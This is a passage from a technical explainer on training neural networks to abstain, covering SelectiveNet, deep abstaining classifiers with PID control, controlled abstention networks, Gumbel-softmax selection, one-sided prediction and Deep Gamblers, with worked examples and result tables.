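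Training computes coverage on small batches, and some batches contain more hard examples than others. Suppose the network gives 80% of the training set a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. In random batches of 128, coverage would vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Batches below the target are penalized, and no opposite penalty applies to batches above it. This adds about 0.7 on average to the incentive to raise coverage, even when coverage over the full dataset exactly meets the target. Larger batches would weaken the effect.

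Dividing by coverage in $r$ also matters. *Selective loss function from SelectiveNet* (justincosentino, 2020), a PyTorch version of the loss, omits this division, so a score rises only if $\ell_i < 2\lambda(c-\phi)$. Once coverage reaches the target, the right-hand side is zero and every score falls, even for the easiest examples. Under the published formula, scores still rise for examples with below-average losses.

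### Why the auxiliary head is there

Early in training, the network has not yet learned basic features such as edges and textures, so its losses are a poor guide to which inputs are inherently hard. If some examples have slightly lower losses by chance, their scores rise relative to those of other examples. The prediction head then gives them more weight and improves on them, which lowers their losses further. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that without the auxiliary head, the network would focus on a fraction $c$ of the training set too early and overfit to the wrong subset.

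The auxiliary head prevents this by training the shared body on every example. In the batch above, the worst example has 7% of the weight in the prediction head's loss but 25% in the auxiliary head's. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its combined weight is 16%. Even an example with a score of zero keeps half the weight it would have in ordinary training.

This makes the reweighting of the body fairly mild. Suppose coverage is 0.8 and the scores are all 0 or 1. In the body, an example that the network answers has 1.125 times its ordinary weight and one it abstains on has half, a ratio of 2.25. But the prediction head's own layer learns nothing from examples with a score of zero. If the loss changes what the network learns about answered inputs, excluding those examples from the last layer may matter as much as reweighting the body.

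Geifman and El-Yaniv call the auxiliary head essential. Their argument is plausible, but the paper does not test it, since it gives no error rates for a network without the head. They do say that a very small $\alpha$ leads to poor selective risk, but removing the head corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Because $\alpha$ multiplies the selective loss, a very small value instead leaves the prediction and selection heads with almost no training signal.

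### Error rates on three image datasets

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Cats vs. Dogs. They used VGG-16, a standard image network from 2014, as the main body, with a smaller fully connected layer, batch normalization and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage target, using 300 passes through the training data.

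They compared these with one standard network that had the same body and was trained to answer every input. It abstained using either softmax response or Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Monte Carlo dropout takes much more computation, but it did only about as well as softmax response on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and somewhat better on Cats vs. Dogs at the lowest coverages.

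The table gives the selective error of SelectiveNet (SN) and of softmax response (SR) on the test images.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10, SN | CIFAR-10, SR | SVHN, SN | SVHN, SR | Cats vs. Dogs, SN | Cats vs. Dogs, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.16% | 4.55% | 1.40% | 1.39% | 1.62% | 1.91% |
| 0.90 | 2.43% | 2.89% | 0.82% | 0.89% | 0.93% | 1.10% |
| 0.85 | 1.43% | 1.78% | 0.60% | 0.70% | 0.56% | 0.82% |
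| 0.80 | 0.86% | 1.05% | 0.53% | 0.61% | 0.35% | 0.68% |
| 0.75 | 0.48% | 0.63% | – | – | – | – |
| 0.70 | 0.32% | 0.42% | – | – | – | – |

SelectiveNet has the lower error in every comparison except SVHN at 0.95 coverage, where the two methods have the same error. The relative reduction in error tends to grow as coverage falls. On CIFAR-10 it is 9% at 0.95 coverage and 24% at 0.70, and on Cats vs. Dogs it reaches 48% at 0.80.

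The absolute differences are small because these networks are already accurate. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at a coverage of 0.80 SelectiveNet makes about 69 mistakes on 8,000 answers and softmax response makes about 84. At a coverage of 0.70, the counts are roughly 22 and 29. On Cats vs. Dogs at a coverage of 0.80, the counts are 14 and 27 out of 4,000.

These results don't identify the cause of the gain. The standard network classifies 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so if it ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, it would make no mistakes at coverages up to 0.90. Better ranking alone could therefore account for the whole difference at those coverages. Later researchers questioned whether the selection head was responsible for the gain.

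An independent comparison in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) was less favorable to SelectiveNet. They ran the public SelectiveNet code on the same three datasets with a different body, ResNet-32, and used validation images to choose among 40 values of $c$ and 100 thresholds. They compared it with softmax response at three low error targets per dataset, and SelectiveNet answered fewer test images in eight of the nine cases. On CIFAR-10, with mistakes on about 1% of all images, SelectiveNet answered 64.5% and softmax response answered 67.2%.

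They also compared the methods at a coverage of about 0.90. On CIFAR-10, both methods made mistakes on about 6.5% of all images. On Cats vs. Dogs, SelectiveNet made mistakes on 3.3% and softmax response on 2.3%. Gangrade and colleagues' standard network had an error of 9.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.8% for the original one, so the studies differ in more than the choice of body. Even so, a developer with a new architecture can't assume that SelectiveNet will beat a threshold on softmax response.

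### Predicting a number instead of a class

SelectiveNet also works for regression, where the network predicts a number and has no softmax response to threshold. Only the prediction loss changes, from cross-entropy to squared error. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on 1,030 samples of concrete, predicting each sample's strength from its ingredients and age. The network's body had one hidden layer of 64 units.

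At a coverage of 0.70, SelectiveNet's mean squared error was 27.9, which is 17% lower than Monte Carlo dropout's 33.7. It was 4% lower at a coverage of 0.90 and 7% lower at 0.50. The advantage of 26.81% to 30.48% given in the paper's text is a mistake, because those figures are SelectiveNet's mean squared errors at coverages of 0.50 and 0.80.

Ordinary training choices made a larger difference. When Salem and colleagues trained SelectiveNet on the same dataset, they lowered the learning rate in stages instead of keeping it constant, and credited this with a substantial improvement. The error at 0.70 coverage was 18.6. Even at full coverage it was 32.8, compared with 38.5 in the original experiment. They also started from a higher learning rate and used their own random split of the data, so the schedule may not explain the whole drop. They did not retrain the Monte Carlo dropout baseline,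 so it is unclear how much of SelectiveNet's original lead would remain if both methods had a better schedule.

### What the body learns about inputs it will not answer

In the exam analogy, Alice does better because she doesn't study topics she will skip. Geifman and El-Yaniv looked for a similar effect by comparing the representations of two CIFAR-10 networks, a SelectiveNet with a coverage target of 0.7 and the standard network. They plotted the 512-number representations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together.

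In the standard network's plot, even the inputs it would abstain on formed fairly separate clusters by class. In SelectiveNet's plot, those inputs were much more mixed, and most lay in one central cluster. Airplanes, ships and birds overlapped, as did several kinds of animal. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that SelectiveNet does not use capacity to separate inputs it abstains on, which may leave more for the others. The central cluster may also make it easier for the selection head to recognize inputs to abstain on.

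The plots are consistent with this idea but are weak evidence for it. The two networks abstain on different inputs, and SelectiveNet may simply have abstained on those that are hardest to separate. t-SNE also distorts distances when it flattens 512 dimensions into two. The auxiliary head complicates the explanation, because half of the training loss still rewards the body for separating every example. The plots also don't show whether any capacity saved on the abstained inputs improved the answers to the others.

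### Does each target need its own network?

The theory in the previous section allows for a classifier that is best at one coverage but not at another. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested how much the target matters by training SelectiveNets for five coverages on CIFAR-10 and resetting each network's threshold to reach each of the five. The table gives the networks' selective errors in percent, averaged over three runs, with softmax response in the last row for comparison.

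| Trained for | Tested at 0.70 | Tested at 0.75 | Tested at 0.80 | Tested at 0.85 | Tested at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.47 | 2.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 2.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 2.43 |
| Softmax response | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 2.89 |

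Geifman and El-Yaniv emphasize that the network trained for a given coverage is always close to the best at that coverage, with overlapping standard errors. But it has the lowest error outright in only one of the five columns, 0.75. At 0.80, the network trained for 0.90 has an error of 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for the one trained for 0.80. The difference is about one standard error, so the network trained for 0.90 may not be better.

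The training target seems to matter more when it is far from the coverage in use. At 0.70 coverage, the network trained for 0.90 has an error of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 0.70. It is also the only SelectiveNet in the table that does worse than softmax response. Its three runs varied a lot, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. But among the other networks, error at 0.70 coverage also rises, from 0.34% to 0.37%, as the training target moves from 0.80 to 0.85. Similarly, networks trained for 0.70 and 0.75 do somewhat worse at 0.90 coverage than the rest.

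Most of SelectiveNet's advantage on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on matching the target exactly. At a coverage of 0.80, all five networks have errors between 0.79% and 0.88%, compared with 1.05% for softmax response. The choice of target changes the error by less than 0.1 percentage points, while switching from softmax response to any of the five networks lowers it by at least 0.17.

A developer who needs several coverages between 0.70 and 0.90 could train one SelectiveNet for 0.80 and change only its threshold. In this experiment, its error was at most 0.07 percentage points higher than that of a network trained for the coverage being used, or about five extra mistakes on 7,500 answers. Retraining looks more worthwhile when a network trained for 0.90 is needed at 0.70. A network trained for 0.70 would make about 13 fewer mistakes on 7,000 answers, if the measured difference is real. The experiment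 covers one dataset and a narrow range of targets, so it doesn't show whether a network trained for 0.80 would do well at a coverage of 0.30, or on a task where the classifier makes many more mistakes.

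## What other training methods hold a network to a chosen abstention rate?

SelectiveNet's coverage penalty usually leaves coverage slightly below the target. Other methods use a separate penalty for abstaining and adjust it during training, which can close that gap. Most of these replace the selection head with an abstention class, an extra output beside the real classes whose probability represents "don't know".

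### The deep abstaining classifier

Sunil Thulasidasan and colleagues introduced the deep abstaining classifier (DAC) in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019) to train networks on data with some wrong labels. An ordinary network eventually memorizes the wrong labels, but a DAC can abstain on suspicious examples during training and learn mainly from the rest.

Let $p_{\text{abs}}$ be the probability of the abstention class, $q = 1 - p_{\text{abs}}$ the combined probability of the real classes, and $p_y$ the probability of the labeled class. The loss on one example is

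$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAC}} = -q \log\frac{p_y}{q} - \alpha \log q.$$

The ratio $p_y/q$ is the probability that the labeled class would have if there were no abstention class. The first term is therefore the ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $q$, and the second penalizes abstaining. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of this penalty and is unrelated to SelectiveNet's mixing weight, which is also called $\alpha$.

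If the ordinary cross-entropy on an example is $\ell$, the loss is lowest at $q = \alpha/\ell$ when $\ell$ exceeds $\alpha$, and at $q = 1$ otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best abstention probability, $1 - q$, is 0.75 for an example with a cross-entropy of 2 and zero for one with a cross-entropy of 0.4.

With a fixed $\alpha$, the abstention rate drifts to zero or to 100% if training continues for long enough, as Thulasidasan argued in the doctoral thesis *Deep Learning with Abstention* (2020). The network keeps learning the labels of examples it abstains on, so their cross-entropy eventually falls below $\alpha$ and it stops abstaining. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the network instead abstains on everything before it has learned much, and the gradients vanish. Experiments with twenty fixed values of $\alpha$ between 0.014 and 3.0 illustrated this drift to either extreme on data with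 10% wrong labels.

The original DAC therefore changes $\alpha$ on a schedule. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy for a few epochs, or passes through the data. It then sets $\alpha$ low enough that the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, and raises it by the same amount each epoch. This schedule has no target abstention rate, and the abstention rate eventually falls to zero, so the developer has to stop training when the error on clean validation data is lowest.

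In one experiment, Thulasidasan added a smudge to some photographs and gave them random labels. The DAC learned to abstain on most smudged test images and on very few others. When all the training images of monkeys had random labels, it abstained on about 80% of the test images of monkeys.

The DAC can also clean a training set. Thulasidasan randomized 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, trained a DAC and discarded the images it abstained on. An ordinary network trained on the remaining images was 86.3% accurate, compared with 79.7% for one trained on the full set. Discarding exactly the mislabeled images would have given 88.9%. The final network answers every input, so the gain comes from better training data and provides little evidence about the value of abstaining on new inputs.

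Two later projects applied the DAC to cancer pathology reports. *Why I'm not Answering* (2020) tunes $\alpha$ to maximize accuracy while keeping the abstention rate below an upper bound. It warns that a classifier with 70% accuracy usually can't become perfect by abstaining on 30% of its inputs. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) gives each of five tasks its own abstention class and aims for a minimum accuracy, which is bounded improvement rather than bounded abstention.

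Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, extended the method to networks that assign a class to every pixel. If $\tilde\eta$ is the estimated fraction of wrong labels, their penalty is

$$\alpha\left|\log\frac{1-\tilde\eta}{1-p_{\text{abs}}}\right|.$$

The new losses' penalty is zero when the abstention probability equals $\tilde\eta$, whereas the DAC's penalty is zero only when that probability is zero. On images of cataract surgery with 15% label noise, the DAC's abstention rate rose sharply early in training and then fell to zero. With one of the new losses, the rate levelled off at about 15%. An earlier variant, the informed DAC, penalizes the squared difference between $\tilde\eta$ and the batch's abstention rate, much like a two-sided version of SelectiveNet's penalty. Its abstention rate stayed above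 zero but fluctuated widely.

With 25% label noise, the best of the new methods reached an average overlap of 66.4% with the correct regions, compared with 61.0% for the same loss without abstention. With no added noise, the scores were 77.0% and 76.5%, so abstention helped mostly when labels were wrong. The new penalty also sets the abstention rate only loosely, because it is zero when every pixel has a 15% probability of abstention, which doesn't mean the network abstains on 15% of the pixels.

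### Steering the price with feedback

Thulasidasan used PID control, a method from engineering, to hold a DAC at a chosen abstention rate. In a heating system, for example, the user chooses a setpoint, such as 20°C, a sensor measures the temperature, and a controller adjusts the heating according to the error, which is the difference between the setpoint and the measured temperature. For a DAC, the setpoint is an abstention rate, the measurement is the share of recent training examples the network abstained on, and the controller adjusts $\alpha$.

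PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up past errors, so even a small error produces a large correction if it persists. The derivative term responds to the change in the error and can reduce overshooting. With $e_t$ as the setpoint minus the measured rate at step $t$, Thulasidasan's controller computes

$$u_t = K_p e_t + K_i \sum_{s \le t} e_s + K_d (e_t - e_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_t = \max(0,\ \alpha_{t-1} - u_t).$$

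The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set the strength of each term. Thulasidasan used 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 in every experiment.

Suppose the setpoint is 30%, $\alpha$ is 0.50, and the measured abstention rate has just fallen from 22% to 20%. The error has risen from 0.08 to 0.10. If the errors so far add up to 0.50, then

$$u_t = 0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.061,$$

and $\alpha$ falls to 0.439. This makes abstaining cheaper, so the network abstains more often. If the rate overshoots 30%, the errors become negative and $\alpha$ eventually rises again.

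SelectiveNet's penalty resembles a controller with only a proportional term, which exerts pressure only when there is some error in coverage. Here the abstention penalty $\alpha$ accumulates earlier corrections, so it can stay at the necessary level when the error is zero. The controller must also keep lowering $\alpha$ during training, because the network gradually memorizes the examples it abstains on.

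The abstention rate of a single batch is noisy, so Thulasidasan's controller uses a moving average that gives recent batches more weight. With a setpoint of 10%, the rate settled after about 60 epochs. It also settled with setpoints of 20%, 40% and 60%, though the higher ones took longer. In these experiments the setpoint was the known share of wrong labels. On real data, that share would have to be estimated. Checking about 380 random labels by hand gives an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

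### Controlled abstention networks

Climate scientists have a different reason to abstain. Some states of the ocean and atmosphere make the weather weeks ahead more predictable than others, and forecasters want to recognize these "forecasts of opportunity". Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, built on the DAC to train networks for abstention rates as high as 95%. They replaced its loss with one they call the NotWrong loss:

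$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NW}} = -\log(p_y + p_{\text{abs}}) - \alpha \log(1 - p_{\text{abs}}).$$

The sum $p_y + p_{\text{abs}}$ is the probability that the network either answers correctly or abstains, so the first term of the loss is small whenever the network puts little probability on the wrong classes. Without the second term, the network could reduce its loss to zero by abstaining on every input.

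The loss has a close connection to Chow's rule. Suppose the most likely class for an input is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and the network divides all its probability between that class and abstention. The first term is zero when the class is right and $-\log p_{\text{abs}}$ when it is wrong, so the expected loss is

$$-\varepsilon \log p_{\text{abs}} - \alpha \log(1 - p_{\text{abs}}).$$

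This is lowest at $p_{\text{abs}} = \varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \alpha)$, which exceeds one half when $\varepsilon > \alpha$. If the network abstains whenever the abstention class has the highest probability, it follows Chow's rule with $\alpha$ as the penalty for abstaining. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an input with a 30% chance of error gets an abstention probability of 0.6, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.33. Dividing the probability this way is optimal near the threshold if the second most likely class is at most half as likely as the first.

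A PID controller adjusts $\alpha$ until the abstention rate meets the setpoint. Barnes and Barnes use the velocity form of the controller, which computes each change in $\alpha$ from the latest few errors without keeping a running total. They train in batches of 32, which is too few examples to measure a high abstention rate precisely. At a setpoint of 90%, a batch contains about three answered examples on average, and one batch in 29 contains none. Even if the network doesn't change, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across batches, and the controller keeps reacting to this noise.

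Barnes and Barnes therefore measure the rate over six consecutive batches, or 192 examples. At the same setpoint, the network answers about 19 of these, and the standard deviation drops to about 2 points. Averaging over more batches would reduce the noise further but make the controller slower to detect real changes.

The method was tested on artificial climate data, for which the correct answers were known. Each input is a map of sea-surface temperatures at 900 points, and the network predicts which of ten equally common classes the resulting climate response falls into. Some labels were then deliberately made wrong in three different ways. One task refers to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world.

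| Task | Which labels are wrong | Share of all labels | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| badClasses | All labels in two of the ten classes | 20% | 8,000 |
| mixedLabels | Labels chosen at random | 5% | 8,000 |
| fooENSO | Half of those without a strong El Niño | 35% | 32,000 |

For each task, Barnes and Barnes trained 50 ordinary networks and 50 controlled abstention networks at each setpoint, with different random starting weights. The ordinary networks abstained on the inputs with the lowest softmax response. At most coverages the controlled networks were more accurate, by up to 4.5 percentage points. On mixedLabels, at coverages between 0.4 and 0.8, the best of them matched networks trained only on correctly labeled examples.

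The 4.5-point figure compares the best controlled network with the best ordinary one on the test data, so a developer who trains a single network can't expect the same gain. Every task also contains wrong labels, the problem the DAC loss was designed for, so the results may not carry over to data with accurate labels.

The source of the improvement differed between tasks. On fooENSO, both kinds of network answered similar shares of the reliable inputs, but the controlled networks classified those inputs more accurately. On badClasses, they were also better at avoiding the two classes with wrong labels.

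The NotWrong loss also did better than the DAC loss on these tasks. This may be because the network learns less from examples it is likely to abstain on, many of which have wrong labels. Barnes and Barnes instead suggest that the NotWrong loss pushes harder towards the correct class, but the formulas imply the opposite when the probabilities and $\alpha$ are the same. For an example with $p_y = 0.1$ and $p_{\text{abs}} = 0.5$, the push on the labeled class's raw output is 0.32 under the DAC loss and 0.07 under the NotWrong loss, leaving out a term that is the same in both. With $p_y = 0.8$ and $p_{\text{abs}} = 0.05$, it is 0.14 under both.

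### Abstaining when the answer is a number

Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*, adapted the method to networks that output a numerical prediction and its uncertainty $\sigma$. After initial ordinary training, an example's weight in the loss falls as $1/\sigma^2$ once $\sigma$ exceeds a fixed scale. A penalty multiplied by $\alpha$ discourages the network from giving every example a large $\sigma$. The network abstains when $\sigma$ is above a threshold based on the validation data.

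In one task, they shuffled the correct answers for the 71% of examples without a strong El Niño. Among 20 networks of each kind per setting, the best of the controlled networks had lower errors than the best of the ordinary ones at every coverage, especially below 0.3. Penalizing large weights in the first layer of the ordinary networks narrowed the gap, which suggests that some of the advantage came from reduced overfitting.

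Barnes and Barnes also tried a constant penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$. Without a coverage setpoint, the network settled at a coverage of about 24%, close to the 29% of examples with reliable answers. This doesn't contradict Thulasidasan's argument about constant penalties, which concerns classification and unlimited training, whereas Barnes and Barnes stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved.

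### Making yes-or-no decisions during training

Gumbel-softmax selective networks keep SelectiveNet's three heads and coverage penalty but change how selection works during training. Salem and colleagues use the selection score as the probability of answering instead of as a weight, so an example with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being selected. Each example then counts fully or not at all in the selective loss, just as the trained network either answers or abstains in use.

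Ordinary training can't adjust the weights through such a draw, so the Gumbel-softmax method first moves the randomness into a separate noise term. For a score $g$, it computes

$$z = \log\frac{g}{1-g} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution. The decision is "yes" if $z$ is positive, which happens with probability exactly $g$. To work out how to adjust the weights, training replaces this abrupt decision with the smooth function $1/(1+e^{-z/T})$, where $T$ is called the temperature.

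With $g = 0.8$ and noise of −0.5, $z$ is about 0.89, so the network answers. The smooth function gives 0.54 at a temperature of 5 and 0.9999 at 0.1. A low temperature closely approximates the real decision, but the slope is then nearly zero except when $z$ is close to zero, where it is very steep. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually to avoid the erratic adjustments this would cause early on. In Salem and colleagues' experiments, the schedule implies a final temperature of about 0.8 for image classification and 2.7 for concrete strength, so the smooth function was still far from a yes-or-no decision.

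The table compares the method (GS) with SelectiveNet (SN), using results averaged over five runs. The concrete column gives the mean squared error, and the California column gives the mean error in predicted house prices. ImageNet-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Coverage | Concrete, GS | Concrete, SN | California, GS | California, SN | ImageNet-100, GS | ImageNet-100, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
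| 0.9 | 25.1 | 26.6 | $41,900 | $43,600 | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| 0.7 | 16.2 | 18.6 | $36,600 | $39,700 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.4 | $32,200 | $37,800 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Yes-or-no decisions helped most in regression at low coverage. The California result at 0.5 coverage is the clearest, because the difference of $5,600 is several times the variation between runs. On a third regression dataset, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the gains were small. On ImageNet-100, the advantage had disappeared by 0.6 coverage. Salem and colleagues compared their method only with SelectiveNet, so the results don't show whether it beats a threshold on an ordinary network.

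### One-sided prediction

For each class, the method of Gangrade and colleagues looks for the largest set of inputs that it can assign to that class while including few from other classes. The classifier abstains on any input outside all of these sets, so it needs neither a selection function nor an abstention class. This is a bounded-improvement problem because it maximizes coverage while limiting mistakes, but the trained networks can also be used to meet a coverage target.

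The sets must not overlap, which makes the exact problem hard to solve. Gangrade and colleagues drop this requirement and resolve any overlaps afterwards. They prove that if mistakes can make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, dropping the requirement lowers coverage by at most $2\varepsilon$ from the optimum, or two percentage points when the limit is 1%. The overlaps they measured were much smaller, at most 0.09% of inputs.

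In practice, they train one network with a softmax output $f_k$ for each class $k$. Let $L_k$ be the average of $-\log f_k$ over the examples of class $k$, which is small when the network recognizes them. Let $C_k$ be the average of $-\log(1-f_k)$ over all other examples, which is small when there are few false positives. Training solves the minimax problem

$$\min_{\text{network},\,\varphi}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \sum_k \big[L_k + \lambda_k (C_k - \varphi_k) + \mu \varphi_k\big].$$

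Here $\varphi_k$ is an allowance for false positives in class $k$, and the multiplier $\lambda_k$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Training adjusts the network and the allowances to lower the sum, and adjusts the multipliers to raise it. A multiplier grows while $C_k$ is above its allowance, much as the integral term of a PID controller grows while an error persists. An allowance grows when $\lambda_k$ is above $\mu$ and shrinks when it is below, so all the multipliers equal $\mu$ at equilibrium. The developer chooses $\mu$, and a higher value makes the network more cautious.

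The trained network answers with its most probable class if that class's probability reaches a threshold. This is the softmax response rule, applied to a network trained with a different loss.

Gangrade and colleagues trained networks with 30 values of $\mu$, tried 100 thresholds on each, and chose the best combination on validation data. At a coverage of about 0.90, the chosen network misclassified 4.7% of all CIFAR-10 test images, compared with about 6.5% for both SelectiveNet and softmax response. On Cats vs. Dogs, it misclassified 1.7%, compared with 2.3% for softmax response. On SVHN, it and softmax response were nearly tied at about 1.0%. At full coverage, ordinary training was slightly better on all three datasets. The comparison with softmax response is somewhat uneven because the one-sided prediction network was chosen from 30, while softmax response used one network.

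Gangrade and colleagues took several steps to keep training stable. Their first version of $L_k$ averaged $-\log f_k$ over all examples, including those of other classes, for which $f_k$ should be close to zero. If $f_k$ drops from 0.001 to 0.0001 on such an example, the loss rises from 6.9 to 9.2, although the prediction is practically unchanged. They therefore restricted the average to examples of class $k$. They also started from an ordinary trained network, updated its main body only every 20 epochs, and gave the multipliers a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than the network's.

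### What each method controls

The methods differ in the quantity they hold near a target and in how much data they use to measure it.

| Method | Quantity under control | Measured over |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | Average selection score | One batch |
| Gumbel-softmax | Share of "yes" decisions | One batch |
| DAC with PID control | Abstention rate | Moving average over batches |
| Controlled abstention, classification | Abstention rate | Six batches |
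| One-sided prediction | Average false-positive loss per class | Batches, with multipliers that accumulate |

In theory, the target applies to the expected coverage over all inputs, but each of these methods estimates a related quantity from a sample of training data. A penalty on each batch also penalizes harmless variation. The controllers average out much of this variation, but they respond late. If $\alpha$ changes faster than the network can adapt, the abstention rate can oscillate around the setpoint. None of the methods guarantees the same rate on new inputs. Salem and colleagues still had to equalize coverage on the test set before comparing networks, and Barnes and Barnes accepted checkpoints whose validation abstention rate was within 10 percentage points of the setpoint.

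Since a calibrated threshold can set the coverage, controlling the rate during training is worthwhile only if it lowers the error on the answered inputs. Little evidence shows that lowering this error requires a separate network for each target. Barnes and Barnes trained new classification networks for every setpoint but did not report how well a network trained for one setpoint works at another. With one-sided prediction on CIFAR-10, the same value of $\mu$ was best for all 20 error limits from 0.5% to 10%, so the same network was used for every limit and only its threshold changed.

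## How do methods that put a price on abstention work?

A network can learn when to abstain without using a coverage target during training. Its loss penalizes abstaining less than a mistake but more than a correct answer. After training, the user adjusts a threshold to reach the coverage they need, so one network can serve every target.

### Holding back part of a bet

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, gave a network an abstention class and trained it as if it were betting on horse races. Each input is a race and each class is a horse. The network's output probabilities divide a stake of 1 between the classes and a reserve, $p_{\text{abs}}$. Money on the correct class pays $o$ times the bet, money on the other classes is lost, and the gambler keeps the reserve. One race therefore multiplies the gambler's wealth by $o\,p_y + p_{\text{abs}}$. Over many races these factors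 multiply, so the gambler does best by maximizing the average logarithm, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DG}} = -\log(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abs}}).$$

Suppose $o = 2.2$ and the network puts 0.6 on "cat", 0.02 on "dog" and 0.3 in reserve. If the label is "cat", wealth grows by a factor of 1.62 and the loss is −0.48. If it is "dog", wealth shrinks to 0.344 of its starting value and the loss is 1.07. Ordinary cross-entropy would give a loss of 3.9 when the correct class has probability 0.02, so the reserve makes the loss from a mistake much smaller.

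An ideal learner, which knows the true probability $\eta_k$ of each class, reserves its whole stake when no class has a probability above $1/o$. To see why, start with everything in reserve and move a small amount $\varepsilon$ to class $k$. The expected logarithm of wealth changes from zero to

$$\eta_k \log(1 + (o-1)\varepsilon) + (1-\eta_k)\log(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon\,(o\,\eta_k - 1).$$

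This is positive only if $\eta_k > 1/o$. If every class is at or below that level, small bets don't help, and larger bets don't either because the expected logarithm is concave in the stakes. With $o = 2.2$, the cutoff is about 0.45. The payoff must be between 1 and the number of classes $m$. Below 1, even a bet on a class that is certain to be correct loses money. Above $m$, spreading the stake evenly over all classes guarantees a profit, so the gambler never needs a reserve.

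When only one class is worth a bet, the best reserve is $o(1-\eta)/(o-1)$, where $\eta$ is that class's probability. With $o = 2.2$, the reserve is 0.18 when $\eta = 0.9$ and 0.73 when $\eta = 0.6$. Because the reserve shrinks as $\eta$ increases, it ranks these inputs exactly as the softmax response of an ideal classifier would.

The analogy fails for some ambiguous inputs. If an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog and $o = 2.2$, betting half the stake on each returns 1.1 times the stake whichever is correct. The ideal gambler therefore keeps no reserve, even though a classifier that had to pick one answer would be wrong half the time. A payoff below 2 prevents this, but Liu and colleagues found that 2.2 worked best on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the ideal gambler's behavior doesn't predict a trained network's behavior well. They note that the optimal reserve can be calculated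 from class probabilities without training for it, and they attribute their results to better features inside the network.

A low payoff can also make training collapse. With ten classes, an untrained network's guess has not much more than a 10% chance of being right, so at first the network does best by reserving everything. Once $p_{\text{abs}}$ is close to 1, the gradient that raises the correct class's raw output is about $(o-1)\,p_y$, which is nearly zero, and the network keeps abstaining on every input. On CIFAR-10 this happened at every payoff below 6.3. Liu and colleagues avoided it by training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 of 300 epochs. A high payoff makes the reserves so small that rounding errors disturb their order, and the network does badly at low coverage.

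### A target that drifts towards abstention

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, also used an abstention class, but their loss has no payoff or explicit price. They had developed the method for data with wrong labels, where a network's own predictions can reveal which labels to doubt. Each training example has a target $t$ for its labeled class. The target starts at 1, and after each epoch it moves towards the network's current prediction:

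$$t \leftarrow \alpha\,t + (1-\alpha)\,p_y.$$

Here $\alpha$ is an averaging weight. The loss on the example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAT}} = -t \log p_y - (1-t)\log p_{\text{abs}}.$$

At $t = 1$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. As $t$ falls, the weight shifts to the abstention class. The loss is lowest when the network assigns probability $t$ to the labeled class and $1-t$ to abstention.

Suppose the network keeps assigning a probability of 0.3 to the labeled class of a blurry photograph. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the target after $n$ updates is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9^n$. It falls to 0.93 after one update, 0.71 after five and 0.54 after ten, when abstention has 46% of the weight. If the network later learns to recognize the photograph, $p_y$ rises above $t$ and the target increases again. Examples that the network learns quickly keep targets near 1 throughout.

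The value 0.9 comes from the experiments on wrong labels. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), an extended version of the paper, gives an averaging weight of 0.99 for abstention. With that weight, the target for the same photograph would be 0.93 after ten updates and would take about 105 updates to reach 0.54. The network trained for 300 epochs, so targets still had time to change substantially, but a brief run of poor predictions had little effect.

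Storing a full list of target probabilities for every image would take about 4.5 GB of memory for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes. The abstention loss needs only the target for the labeled class, which is one number per image, so it takes negligible memory.

### How they compared with SelectiveNet

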